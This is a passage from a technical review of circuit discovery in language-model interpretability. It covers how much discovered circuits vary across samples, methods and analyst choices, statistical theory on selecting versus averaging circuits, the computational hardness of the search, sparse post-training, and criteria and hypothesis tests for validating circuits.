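| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
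| Agreement, Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

They did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, so the last average covers fewer cases. Over the five cases in all three columns, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

Méloux and colleagues infer that sampling noise changes circuits more than changes in wording do. But a bootstrap sample and a new sample of the same size should change an average by about the same amount, so the gap between the first two columns suggests the experiments differed in some other way, such as dataset size. The circuits also differed in quality. For the indirect object task in Llama, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the network on 66% of inputs, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. Low overlap between circuits that match the network so poorly is weak evidence of how much working circuits vary.

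GPT-2 small on the indirect object task is a better guide, because its bootstrap circuits disagreed with the network on only 11% of inputs. Their overlap was 0.67, which is what two 20-edge circuits would have if they shared 16 edges. The perfect score on the agreement task is less impressive because that circuit has only one edge.

In GPT-2 small, the overlaps sometimes cluster around several values, as they would if the search switched between a few distinct circuits. Méloux and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove non-identifiability, because a few borderline edges could produce the same pattern. They also say that instability in general may come from small samples or approximation errors that researchers could reduce.

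#### What low overlap can hide

Overlap also falls when one circuit is larger than another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) compares circuits from three random seeds and reports an edge overlap of 0.53 on the indirect object task, but 93% of the smaller circuit's edges were also in the larger one. On three other tasks, the overlap was 0.68 to 0.83, and the larger circuit contained 89% to 95% of the smaller one's edges. Many of these circuits are therefore nearly nested, and the runs differ mainly in how many edges they include.

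Quantities computed from a circuit can vary less between samples than its list of edges does. *CircuitSteer* (2026) averages over the features in a circuit to build a steering vector, which is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuits for toxic text from two samples of examples had an edge overlap of 0.77, and their steering vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.90. For sycophancy, the edge overlap was 0.58 and the cosine similarity was 0.97. Someone who only needs the vector can tolerate much of the disagreement about edges.

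Combining many runs removes the noise that the runs introduce. Anani and colleagues repeated their certification procedure 40 times, with 1,000 random deletions each time. Even for the ten least stable of 100 image classes, the certified circuits had overlaps above 0.95. All 40 repetitions started from the same images, though, so the result doesn't show how much the circuits would change with different images.

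### A more principled estimator

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of variance. Resampling variance is how much a circuit changes when researchers draw new prompts of the same kind, and rephrasing variance is how much it changes when they reword the prompts. Sample-wise variance is how much one circuit's faithfulness varies from prompt to prompt. The paper's new method, CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching), addresses resampling variance.

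Like EAP-IG, CEAP moves the input in small steps from the contrasting version to the original. If a(k) is an edge's activation at step k of K, and g(k) is the gradient there, the two scores are

EAP-IG = (a(K) − a(0)) · the average of g(k) over the steps,

CEAP = the sum over the steps of g(k) · (a(k+1) − a(k)).

EAP-IG gives the gradient at each step the same weight, even if the activation hardly moved during that step. CEAP weights each gradient by how far the activation moved.

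Wu and colleagues give an example in which EAP-IG ranks two edges in the wrong order. Over three equal steps of the input, the first edge's activation rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3. The gradient is 1 in the first and last steps and 0 in the middle one, so the edge's true effect is 2/3. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3, which gives a score of 1.11. The second edge has a steady effect, with a true value of 1, and both EAP-IG and CEAP score it as 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks the weaker edge first, while CEAP scores that edge 2/3 and ranks it second.

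CEAP provably always ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate contributions, one from each edge. Networks don't generally satisfy this condition. CEAP also doesn't help in the example with A and B, where both signals rise evenly and it gives the same scores as EAP-IG.

Wu and colleagues tested the method by drawing four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and comparing the resulting circuits. They used three tasks and four models, with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and kept different templates separate. CEAP's circuits overlapped as much as EAP-IG's or more. Wu and colleagues call the improvement substantial but give no overall figure, only plots for each template and circuit size. CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful than EAP-IG's.

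The theorem also doesn't explain the improvement, because it concerns whether scores rank edges correctly, and a method can rank them wrongly in the same way on every sample. Wu and colleagues believe that EAP-IG behaves like a noisy version of CEAP, which would explain the improvement, but they don't prove it.

### The analyst's choices

Disagreements that come from different settings can't be resolved with more data or a better estimator. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of scoring method, averaging rule and type of ablation. On the greater-than task in Llama-Instruct, the median circuit across these settings had 28 edges. A different combination gave a circuit of 10 edges, only three of which were also in the median circuit, for an overlap of 0.086. Each circuit disagreed with the network on about 20% of inputs. The low overlap is partly due to size, since circuits of 10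 and 28 edges can't have an overlap above 0.36.

Some choices of method make no difference on some tasks. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG returned the same 20 edges whether Méloux and colleagues summed the scores or took their median, and whether they replaced activations with averages or with values from the contrasting sentence. But a version that interpolates between activations instead of inputs returned five edges, only one of which was among the 20, and its circuit error was about the same.

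They also varied the contrasting input by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the tokens, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits was most erratic at a strength of about 0.2. Circuits found with weak and strong noise can differ and both be correct, because one shows which parts respond to a slight disturbance and the other shows which parts respond to a severe one.

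#### Settings against samples

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) directly compared the influence of settings and samples. Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance and ran 15,840 combinations of settings on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, taking every option from a published implementation. The settings were the discovery objective, ablation, contrasting data, evaluation measure, size threshold, prompt variant and sample of prompts. Fewer than half of the combinations (7,561) produced a circuit that met the threshold.

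Mahale summarised each circuit by its size and whether it lay mostly in the early, middle or late layers. Two randomly chosen combinations of settings gave different summaries 73.2% of the time. Fixing the evaluation measure lowered this to 59.4%, the largest reduction from any one setting. Fixing the sample of prompts lowered it only to 73.1%. Almost none of the disagreement in this experiment therefore came from sampling, although small changes in the edges would not alter such coarse summaries.

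The median overlap between these circuits was 4%, which exaggerates how much they conflict. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and about 18% of pairs compare a 10-edge circuit with a 10,000-edge one. The overlap in such a pair can't exceed 0.1%, even if the larger circuit contains the smaller. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only by their layers, the disagreement fell to 27%. For random circuits of the same sizes, it was 38%.

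Mahale also disputes the idea that such circuits are the same mechanism with different edges, because two circuits were hardly more likely than chance to be right on the same sentences. But this doesn't rule out a shared mechanism, since accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size. Circuits that are close to guessing can't agree much beyond chance, and two accurate circuits can share a mechanism but make different occasional mistakes. Makou and colleagues found evidence for a shared mechanism when they kept the settings fixed. When they moved ACDC's threshold one step up or down, circuit size changed by a factor of two or three, but transfer performance changed by at most 5.5 percentage points.

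#### A choice that creates agreement

A hidden setting can also make circuits look more alike than they are. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to choose the next step of simple logical proofs. They compared an ordinary network with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. For each circuit, they listed the ten attention heads with the most routing connections. The two networks' lists had an average overlap of 0.666, equivalent to sharing eight of the ten heads.

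However, many heads had equal scores, and the software had broken ties by taking the heads in numerical order. Both lists therefore tended to include the same low-numbered heads. When Sheng and Fu kept the same circuits and scores but broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to about 0.028, or roughly half a head in common.

This comparison involved two different networks, so it doesn't measure disagreement between runs on one network. When Sheng and Fu repeated the extraction on a single network and compared groups of connections, the overlap was 0.78 to 0.80. Random selections of the same size had overlaps of 0.75 to 0.77, so the high overlap is only weak evidence that the extraction is stable.

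### Real differences between inputs

Wu and colleagues attribute the variation in circuits across rephrased prompts to the network itself. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and compared the circuits across templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups, and the circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups.

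Makou and colleagues' transfer tests showed that low overlap alone can't establish different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues found average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 between variants of a task. The bootstrap runs of Méloux and colleagues on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small had an average overlap of 0.67, so variants near the top of the range may differ little more than repeated runs do. Wu and colleagues tested transfer between two agreement prompts. With the first prompt's circuit, the network's preference for the right verb form on the second prompt changed from 0.12 to −0.22, so it favoured the wrong form. In the other direction, the preference fell only from 0.35 to 0.26. They tested only one hand-picked pair, so we can't tell from this result how common such failures are.

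*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* argues that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since the task can appear in countless templates. The paper's conference abstract calls a complete circuit impossible. The evidence doesn't support this stronger claim, because countless templates could still rely on a small number of mechanisms.

Training a network to use fewer weights didn't clearly make the circuits for different templates more alike. Wu and colleagues tested code models from earlier work on sparse transformers on choosing the right closing quotation mark. As the number of non-zero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million, the overlap between templates rose from 0.31 to 0.34. Overlap between unrelated tasks rose by a similar amount, so the sparser networks may just reuse the same parts across tasks.

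#### Differences that follow a pattern

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) compares the importance scores of all edges, so it needs no threshold for selecting edges. Sun divides a task into subtasks, ranks the edges by score in each, and measures the correlation between rankings. A model counts as stable if the average correlation exceeds a chosen value for every way of dividing the task under study.

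Sun divided addition in Gemma-2-2B into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the subtasks formed about five groups, such as sums of two equally long numbers and sums with the longer number first. The model's accuracy also depended on the order of the numbers. It solved 70% of problems with a six-digit number followed by a two-digit one, but only 47% when the two-digit number came first.

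Sampling noise is unlikely to produce such regular groups, so these differences probably reflect how the model treats different inputs. The number of groups is less certain because it depends on the threshold; at a threshold of 0.4, all 64 subtasks form one group.

In another experiment, Sun split questions about sports into five random groups. The groups should differ only by chance, so the correlation between their rankings measures sampling noise. This correlation rose in both models tested when the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. Random splits of the addition problems would have given a useful baseline for the 64 subtasks, but Sun doesn't report any.

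#### Differences that the measure exaggerates

Sample-wise variance is mostly harmless, according to Wu and colleagues. They define a circuit's unfaithfulness on one prompt as

| 1 − (circuit's effect / full network's effect) |,

where the effect is the change in the output measure between the contrasting and original inputs. Dividing by a small number can make a small error look enormous. If the full network's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.11, unfaithfulness is 10. If the effects are 0.80 and 0.60, it is only 0.25, although the circuit is off by twice as much.

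For one agreement prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.27 with 31 edges and rose to about 80 in a larger circuit. Such extremes occurred even when Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt, so averaging scores across prompts was not the main cause. They recommend summing the effects over all prompts before dividing. In the two-prompt example, this gives 0.12, while averaging the two scores gives 5.1. But summing lets errors in opposite directions partly cancel, as they do in this example.

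Some of the variation is real. When the network's effect is weak, the most important edges account for a smaller share of it, so a circuit of fixed size captures less.

### What to report and which remedy to use

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat circuit discovery on at least 100 bootstrap datasets and report the average overlap between the resulting circuits and the relative variation in circuit error. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is at least 0.8. Two circuits of 100 edges would need to share 89 edges to reach that threshold. In their own bootstrap results, only the one-edge circuit reaches it.

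A fixed minimum for overlap, such as 0.8, can mislead in both directions. Sheng and Fu's repeated extractions had an overlap close to 0.8, barely above that of random selection, and two circuits can score well below 0.8 even when one contains nearly all of the other. Overlap is therefore more informative when reported with a random baseline and the share of the smaller circuit that the larger one contains. Sheng and Fu also ask researchers to state how they broke ties. Méloux and colleagues recommend varying the settings and the strength of the contrast to show how much the result depends on the analyst's choices.

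The remedies work on different sources of disagreement:

| Source | More data | Better estimator | Averaging | Splitting the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Yes | Sometimes, if its scores vary less | Reduces noise between runs, but can't replace missing data | No, each group has fewer examples |
| Approximation | Removes random errors only | Yes | Helps if the methods make different errors | No |
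| Analyst's choice | No | No, choices remain | Shows the spread, but depends on the settings included | No |
| Real variation between inputs | Measures it more precisely | Measures it more precisely | No, it hides the differences | Yes, if the groups match the mechanisms |

Splitting the inputs into groups increases the sampling error in each group's average scores, because each average uses fewer prompts. Dividing 1,000 prompts into ten equal groups leaves 100 in each, which makes this error about three times as large if the scores vary as much within groups as they did overall. If the groups match real mechanisms, the scores within each group should vary less, which offsets some of the increase.

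## What selection and averaging must assume

Selecting one circuit and averaging over many both depend on assumptions about the network and the experiment. Unlimited data would remove sampling error, but it would not prove that one circuit should be selected or that the weights in an average describe the network. Statisticians have worked out many of these assumptions for regression.

### Finding the right set and predicting well

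An analyst may want to identify the variables that affect the outcome, or just to predict the outcome accurately. *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?* (Yang, 2005) showed that these goals conflict in regression. As *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) summarises the theorem, no selection procedure can both find the true model with probability approaching one as the data grow and achieve the best worst-case rate of prediction error.

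AIC and BIC, two standard rules for choosing a model, show why. In the simplest case, AIC keeps a variable if its estimated effect exceeds about 1.4 standard errors. BIC's cutoff rises with the amount of data and is about 3.0 standard errors at 10,000 observations. At that sample size, BIC keeps an irrelevant variable only 0.2% of the time, while AIC does so 16% of the time at any sample size. But if a variable has a real effect of 2 standard errors, BIC drops it 85% of the time and AIC 28%. Dropping this variable adds four times as much squared error as estimating its effect would.

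The theorem concerns the worst case, so a method can sometimes combine the two strengths. *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction* (Casella, 2009) mentions attempts to do so, including penalties that adapt to the data.

The conflict also affects the lasso, because analysts usually choose the strength of its penalty by prediction accuracy. Leng, Lin and Wahba (2006), in *A Note on the Lasso and Related Procedures in Model Selection*, proved that the lasso tuned this way does not, in general, select the right variables consistently. The penalty shrinks the coefficients of relevant variables as well as those of irrelevant ones, so tuning for prediction leads to a weak penalty, which lets irrelevant variables in.

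### When the lasso finds the right set

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when the lasso can find the right set of variables. They assume that the outcome is a sum of separate effects plus random noise, and that only a few variables have an effect. The smallest real effect must also be large enough to detect. It may shrink as the number of observations, n, grows, but more slowly than the noise in the estimates, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Under these conditions the number of candidate variables can far exceed n.

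The remaining requirement, the irrepresentable condition, concerns correlations between variables. For every irrelevant variable,

| C₂₁ · C₁₁⁻¹ · sign(β₁) | ≤ 1 − η.

Here C₁₁ contains the correlations among the relevant variables, C₂₁ contains those between irrelevant and relevant variables, sign(β₁) lists the direction of each real effect as +1 or −1, and η is any fixed positive number. To check the condition, one predicts each irrelevant variable from the relevant ones, reverses the sign of each coefficient whose variable has a negative effect, and adds up the coefficients. The absolute value of the total must be below 1.

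Zhao and Yu give an example with two relevant variables, X₁ and X₂, and an irrelevant one constructed as

X₃ = ⅔ X₁ + ⅔ X₂ + ⅓ noise.

If the real effects are 2 and 3, the total is 4/3 and the condition fails. With 1,000 observations, the lasso picked X₃ first and never removed it. One unit of X₃ contains two thirds of a unit each of X₁ and X₂ and adds 1 to the penalty, while including those amounts separately would add 4/3. More data doesn't change this. If the effects are −2 and 3, the total is 0 because adding X₃ improves the fit to one variable's effect and worsens the fit to the other's. The lasso then finds the right set.

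The condition is sufficient and nearly necessary, but it often fails when many variables are relevant. Zhao and Yu drew random correlation matrices for 64 variables. The condition held in 69% of them when 8 variables were relevant, 4% when 16 were, and none when 32 were.

### Random ablations as regression data

In Bair and colleagues' regression on random ablations, each variable is a column that records which runs removed a given head. Geneticists must accept the correlations that exist between genes, but circuit researchers choose which heads to remove in each run. If they remove heads independently at random, the columns are correlated only by chance. Zhao and Yu prove that the irrepresentable condition holds when columns are exactly uncorrelated.

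With 100 runs, the chance correlation between two columns is typically about 0.1. If five heads matter, the total in the condition is typically about 0.2 for an irrelevant head, well below the limit of 1. If 50 heads matter, it is typically about 1, so roughly a third of the irrelevant heads would violate the condition. Random masks therefore make the condition easy to meet if few heads matter or the analyst can do many runs.

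The assumption that effects add up is harder to defend. Suppose removing heads A and B together lowers accuracy by 50 points, but removing either one alone does nothing. If each run removes every head independently with probability r, the best additive model gives A and B coefficients of −50r each, even with unlimited runs. At r = 0.05, each coefficient is only −2.5 points, which noise can easily hide. At r = 0.5, each would be −25, but a network without half its heads may not work at all. The coefficients therefore depend on the analyst's choice of r as well as on the network.

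Adding a column for each pair of heads would allow for such interactions, but the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B would require 523,776 extra columns, and few runs would remove any given pair. Yavuz found that additivity was a good approximation for groups of 12 neurons, but Yavuz's way of choosing those neurons tended to leave out backup components.

Even where additivity holds, tuning the penalty to predict well would let in irrelevant heads. Zhao and Yu note that this happens even when the columns are uncorrelated. Keeping a fixed number of heads, as Bair and colleagues did, limits the mistakes, but researchers must then decide separately how many heads matter.

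### What exponential weighting guarantees

Averaging avoids the irrepresentable condition if the goal is prediction. Rigollet and Tsybakov (2010), in *Exponential Screening and optimal rates of sparse estimation*, fit a separate regression to every subset of M variables and average the results. A subset of size k gets a weight proportional to

prior · exp( −(sum of squared errors) / 4σ² − k/2 ),

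where σ² is the variance of the noise. They prove that the expected squared error of the averaged prediction is at most

error of the best sparse model + (9σ²k/n) · log(1 + eM/k) + (8σ²/n) · log 2,

where e ≈ 2.718 and k is the number of variables in the best sparse model, the one that gives the lowest bound. With 1,000 variables, 10,000 observations and k = 5, the two added terms come to about 3% of the noise variance.

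The theorem holds however the variables correlate. If two columns are identical, no amount of data can show which is the real cause, but the average can split its weight between them and predict just as well. The comparable bound for the lasso also requires a limit on how nearly combinations of columns can cancel out. Without that limit, the lasso's bound usually shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n rather than 1/n. Rigollet and Tsybakov found, to their surprise, that nearly uncorrelated designs, which suit the lasso, are the hardest case for prediction.

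Circuits differ from these regressions because nobody refits a circuit's weights to the data. The theorem that Høgsgaard and colleagues proved in 2026 is a closer match because it concerns averaging over a fixed list of predictors. It holds for any distribution of inputs, and they show that its bound can't be improved by a constant factor. But it requires a bounded loss, so it doesn't cover KL divergence, which is unbounded. The guarantee also fails if the temperature is below some constant, because the weights then come too close to selecting the single best-scoring predictor, or if the temperature keeps rising as the data grow.

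Both theorems concern the averaged prediction, so neither shows that the individual weights are right. In the example with A, B and C, {A, C} and {B, C} give the same output. Moving all the weight from one to the other would leave the averaged output unchanged but greatly change the inclusion probabilities of A and B. Predicting the output also achieves little here, because researchers can run the network.

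### What averaging needs in turn

The analyst first needs a list of candidate circuits. The guarantee is relative to the best circuit on the list, so if they are all poor, the average may be poor too. The analyst must also fix the list before seeing the data used for weighting. Someone who runs ACDC on 200 sentences and then weights the resulting circuits on the same sentences does not have the guarantee, and would need fresh sentences for the weighting.

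The prior determines how much a larger circuit has to improve the fit. Rigollet and Tsybakov use a prior in which the total share given to all subsets of size k at least halves with each additional variable. That share is divided among so many subsets that each one gets very little. For a circuit of 68 edges out of 32,491, the prior is about exp(−535) times that of the empty circuit. If the circuit lowered the loss by 0.5 relative to the empty one, at a temperature of 4 it would take about 4,300 sentences to offset its lower prior. A component that has no effect on the loss keeps its prior probability, so an idle fourth component in the A, B and C example would still have an inclusion probability of 12%.

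The temperature is harder to justify for a network than for ordinary data. Rigollet and Tsybakov set it to 4σ², so the noise in the measurements determines how sharply the weights favour the best fit. A network always gives the same output for the same input, so it has no such noise. The analyst can also generate any number of sentences, and this number affects the weights. In the A, B and C example, ten times as many sentences at the same temperature would move almost all the weight to {A, B, C}. The even split at 200 sentences came from the balance between fit and size, not from doubt about any fact concerning A and B.

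Averaging over a large list also requires a sampler that reaches every good region, and a chain that changes one component at a time may get stuck in one. *High-Dimensional Statistics* describes a general form of this problem, the overlap gap property. In some problems, including certain forms of sparse regression, the subsets with low loss form separate clusters, and a random starting point is usually in a cluster that doesn't contain the true answer. This rules out gradient descent and some Markov chains, but a different loss function can sometimes remove the barrier.

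Finally, no candidate circuit is exactly true, because the full network produces the behaviour and any smaller circuit leaves something out. A posterior weight of 0.42 is therefore a score relative to the other candidates, rather than the usual 42% chance that a model is the true one. The prediction guarantee still holds, since it only compares the average with the best candidate.

Barbieri and Berger point out that BIC only approximates choosing the most probable model, which is often not the best Bayesian choice for prediction. Many readers had wrongly concluded that Bayesian model selection fails in some settings where no candidate model is true, because Shibata showed in 1983 that BIC predicts worse than AIC there.

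Averaging's assumptions are therefore easier to defend when the aim is to predict an output. For naming the parts responsible, though, selection has the advantage that experiments can test its main assumption. An analyst can remove two heads separately and together, and check whether the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects. No experiment on the network can show that a penalty of 2 or a temperature of 4 is correct, although the analyst can report how the weights change with other values.

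### Assumptions that both share

Selection and averaging both depend on how the analyst divides the network into components. Suppose the analyst splits A in the three-component example into two nodes, A₁ and A₂, which work only together. The network is the same, but a circuit that uses A instead of B is now penalized for an additional component. The probability that a circuit contains all of A falls from 0.58 to 0.13, and the probability that it contains B rises from 0.58 to 0.91. Selection is affected too, because {A, C} and {B, C} tied for the best score before the split, but {B, C} alone has the best score after it.

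The ablation value matters in the same way, since a head that only supplies a constant belongs in the circuit when heads are zeroed but not when they are patched. The size of an average effect depends on the distribution of inputs. If a head lowers the logit difference by 3 on only one sentence in 100, its average effect is 0.03, so either a threshold or a size penalty will tend to exclude it.

### How hard the search is

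Even if every assumption holds, the computation may be infeasible. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the problem for multilayer perceptrons with single neurons as components. They call a circuit sufficient if it gives the network's output with all other neurons removed. Deciding whether a sufficient circuit below a given size exists is NP-complete, even for a single input. No known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

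Finding the smallest circuit is still hard when the network has few layers. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of approximation, including an efficient method that always comes within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit. Requiring the circuit to work on all possible inputs makes the problem even harder.

Averaging with exact exponential weights is also computationally hard. Counting the sufficient circuits is #P-complete, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. If sufficient circuits have a loss of 0, all others have a loss of 1, and size carries no penalty, then at a low enough temperature the sum of all the unnormalised weights is almost exactly the number of sufficient circuits. A method that computes this sum exactly for every network could therefore count them.

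These results concern the worst case, so they don't show that any particular trained network is hard to search. The problem for a single input can also be translated into a standard logic problem for which good solvers exist. A weaker goal, finding a quasi-minimal circuit, is easy to reach. Such a circuit is sufficient and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable to it, but may still contain many unnecessary ones. An analyst can find one by removing neurons in any order until the output changes, then restoring the last one. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, and that this helps explain why its circuits are often larger than necessary.

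### Training the network to be sparser

Some researchers change the network so that fewer components matter, which can make it feasible to test every subset.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave each attention link between two tokens a gate that is open or closed. They trained the model to open as few gates as possible while keeping its prediction loss close to the original. GPT-2 small used 0.22% of its links, with a target loss of 3.50 compared with an original loss of 3.48. OLMo-7B used 0.44%, with a target of 2.29 compared with 2.25. Across several tasks, explaining 90% of the model's preference for the right answer took 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges than before.

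*Circuit Condensation* describes a method that shrinks the circuit for one behaviour at a time. Each round works as follows:

1. Rank the remaining edges with a version of EAP-IG and cut the weakest 30%.
2. Train a small set of additional weights, an adapter, so that the model reproduces the original's outputs through the edges that remain.
3. Accept the cut only if accuracy on held-out examples stays within 5 percentage points of the full network's and perplexity on other text rises by at most 5%. Otherwise undo it and try a smaller cut.

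Over four behaviours in eight models, the final circuits were smaller than EAP-IG circuits from the original network in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The same search without any training gave larger circuits in 29 cases, so most of the reduction came from changing the weights. The results range widely:

| Task and model | Method | Circuit in the original network | Circuit after training |
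|---|---|---|---|
| Copying letters, GPT-2 small | Draye and colleagues | 61 heads | 9 heads |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | *Circuit Condensation* | 61 heads | 24 heads |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | *Circuit Condensation* | 240 edges | 453 edges |
| Python documentation, Qwen3-0.6B | *Circuit Condensation* | 798 edges | 1,877 edges |

Nineteen of the condensed circuits had at most 13 edges, few enough to test every subset. In 11 of them, no smaller subset worked. In the worst case, the method had kept 12 edges where 3 were enough. Training did not make the edges' effects additive. Tests of pairs of edges in 48 runs found interactions in every circuit, including some with only three edges.

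#### Does the new circuit describe the original model?

Sparse training can produce a network that satisfies an assumption the original network violates. Draye and colleagues say that their training lets the model reorganise its connections, so a similar loss before and after training doesn't show that the original model relied on the same nine heads for copying.

*Circuit Condensation* tests the link more directly. In the median run, the condensed circuit gave the same answer as the original model on 96.5% of test examples. This is weak evidence about the mechanism, because the adapter was trained to match the original's outputs. The overlap in edges is better evidence. EAP-IG circuits from the original network contained a median of 100% of the condensed circuit's edges, compared with 8% for random edge sets as large as those EAP-IG circuits. Most of the condensed edges therefore already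 ranked highly before training.

Other results suggest that the computation changed. Of the 24 heads in the condensed circuit for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, 17 are among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The condensed circuit keeps all three main heads that write the answer but drops three of their eight backups. It also fits Wang and colleagues' account better than the original model does. When the researcher swapped the signal that tells the answer-writing heads which name to avoid, the condensed circuit changed its answer as the account predicts in 93% of cases. The original model did so in 64.5%, so over a third of its responses depended on something that the condensed circuit leaves out.

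## What validation can and cannot show

Swapping a signal inside the condensed circuit revealed more about its mechanism than comparing final answers did. Whether a circuit passes validation depends on which experiments researchers run. Some tests can rule out rival circuits, but two circuits with no components in common can both pass even strict tests.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

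In 2022, Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria and applied them to their circuit for the indirect object task. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when the analyst ablates everything outside circuit C, and let M be the full network.

- Faithfulness requires F(C) to be close to F(M).
- Completeness requires the two to stay close under further damage. For every set K of components in the circuit, F(C without K) should be close to F(M without K).
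- Minimality requires every component v to matter. For some set K of other components in the circuit, removing v as well as K should change F noticeably.

Completeness is meant to catch missing parallel routes. In the example where the behaviour needs C and either A or B, the circuit {A, C} is faithful. Removing A from this circuit destroys the behaviour, but removing A from the full network barely affects it because B is still there. {A, C} is therefore incomplete, and so is {B, C}. Only {A, B, C} meets all three criteria, and it counts as minimal because removing A destroys the behaviour once B is gone.

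Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads and therefore about 67 million subsets. They found only small gaps when they tested random sets and whole classes of heads, but a greedy search for the largest gap found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the network's logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete by their own criterion. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that work against the right answer, was about as faithful. Random sets were enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

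The criteria can also accept both a circuit and a smaller one inside it. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes a network where one component does the whole task and two others always output −1 and +1, which cancel. The useful component passes all three criteria alone, and so do the three components together. If the analyst draws the two cancelling components as one, the larger circuit is no longer minimal, so whether it passes depends on how the analyst draws the graph.

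Two circuits can both pass validation even if they share no components. In the exclusive-or network of Hadad and colleagues, one circuit is the x2 component alone, and the other is a pair of components, x1 and the exclusive-or of x1 and x2. If a circuit matches this network exactly, the components outside it must combine to 0. Removing part of the circuit therefore changes the circuit and the network in the same way, so both circuits are complete. Both are also minimal, because removing any component from either circuit leaves its output right on only half of the inputs.

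Wang and colleagues also used their explanation to predict a failure. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating the right name too should confuse it. When they added a sentence that repeated the right name, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated the wrong name. This supports their account of the algorithm, but any circuit that detects repeated names would lead to the same prediction.

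### Testing circuits against null hypotheses

In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests. Each test starts from a null hypothesis and asks whether the data contradict it:

| Test | Null hypothesis | What a rejection means |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the network on about half of the inputs (within 10 percentage points) | The two perform differently |
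| Independence | Once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's scores are unrelated to the full network's | The remainder still has relevant information |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge has more effect than removing an irrelevant edge over 90% of the time | The edge is unnecessary |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits | The circuit beats most random ones |
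| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | The circuit matters more than most random ones |

A circuit passes the equivalence, independence and minimality tests if the data don't reject the null hypothesis, and passes the other two tests if they do. For the minimality test, the researchers needed examples of irrelevant edges, so they added random paths to the circuit and assumed these did nothing useful.

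The tests covered six circuits. Two came from tiny transformers compiled from known programs, and these behaved as an ideal circuit should. Earlier studies had found the other four in trained models. The circuit for induction, which continues a repeated sequence, passed independence and minimality but failed equivalence. The circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The indirect object and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small failed all three of these tests. About 20% of the edges in the indirect object circuit and 50% in the greater-than circuit could be removed with little loss of faithfulness.

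All four circuits did better in comparisons with random circuits. The indirect object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the network's edges. Removing any of the four also did more damage than removing random edges from outside it. But removing the selected circuit did not always do more damage than removing random edges drawn from the whole network.

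In GPT-2 small, patching the selected circuit did more damage than patching the entire network, but this did not happen when Shi and colleagues replaced activations with zeros. One possible reason is that patching only the circuit leaves in place components that work against the right answer.

The equivalence test counts wins regardless of their size. A circuit whose logit difference was 0.01 too low on every sentence would fail, while one that was 2 too high on half of the sentences and 2 too low on the rest would pass. A small dataset makes both the equivalence and independence tests easier to pass, because there is less evidence to reject the null hypothesis. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a bad circuit. Both circuits in the exclusive-or network pass the independence test, since removing either one leaves a network that always outputs 0.

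Since then, researchers have built a shared benchmark for discovery methods, put confidence intervals on circuits' scores, and proved that some circuits agree with their networks.

### A benchmark for discovery methods

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, evaluates methods instead of individual circuits. It covers the indirect object task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, in GPT-2 small and three newer models. Researchers can develop their methods on public data, but the final ranking uses a private test set.

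Each method produces circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that has a share k of the edges, the benchmark's two scores are

CPR = the area under f(k) from k = 0 to 1,

CMD = the area between f(k) and 1 over the same range.

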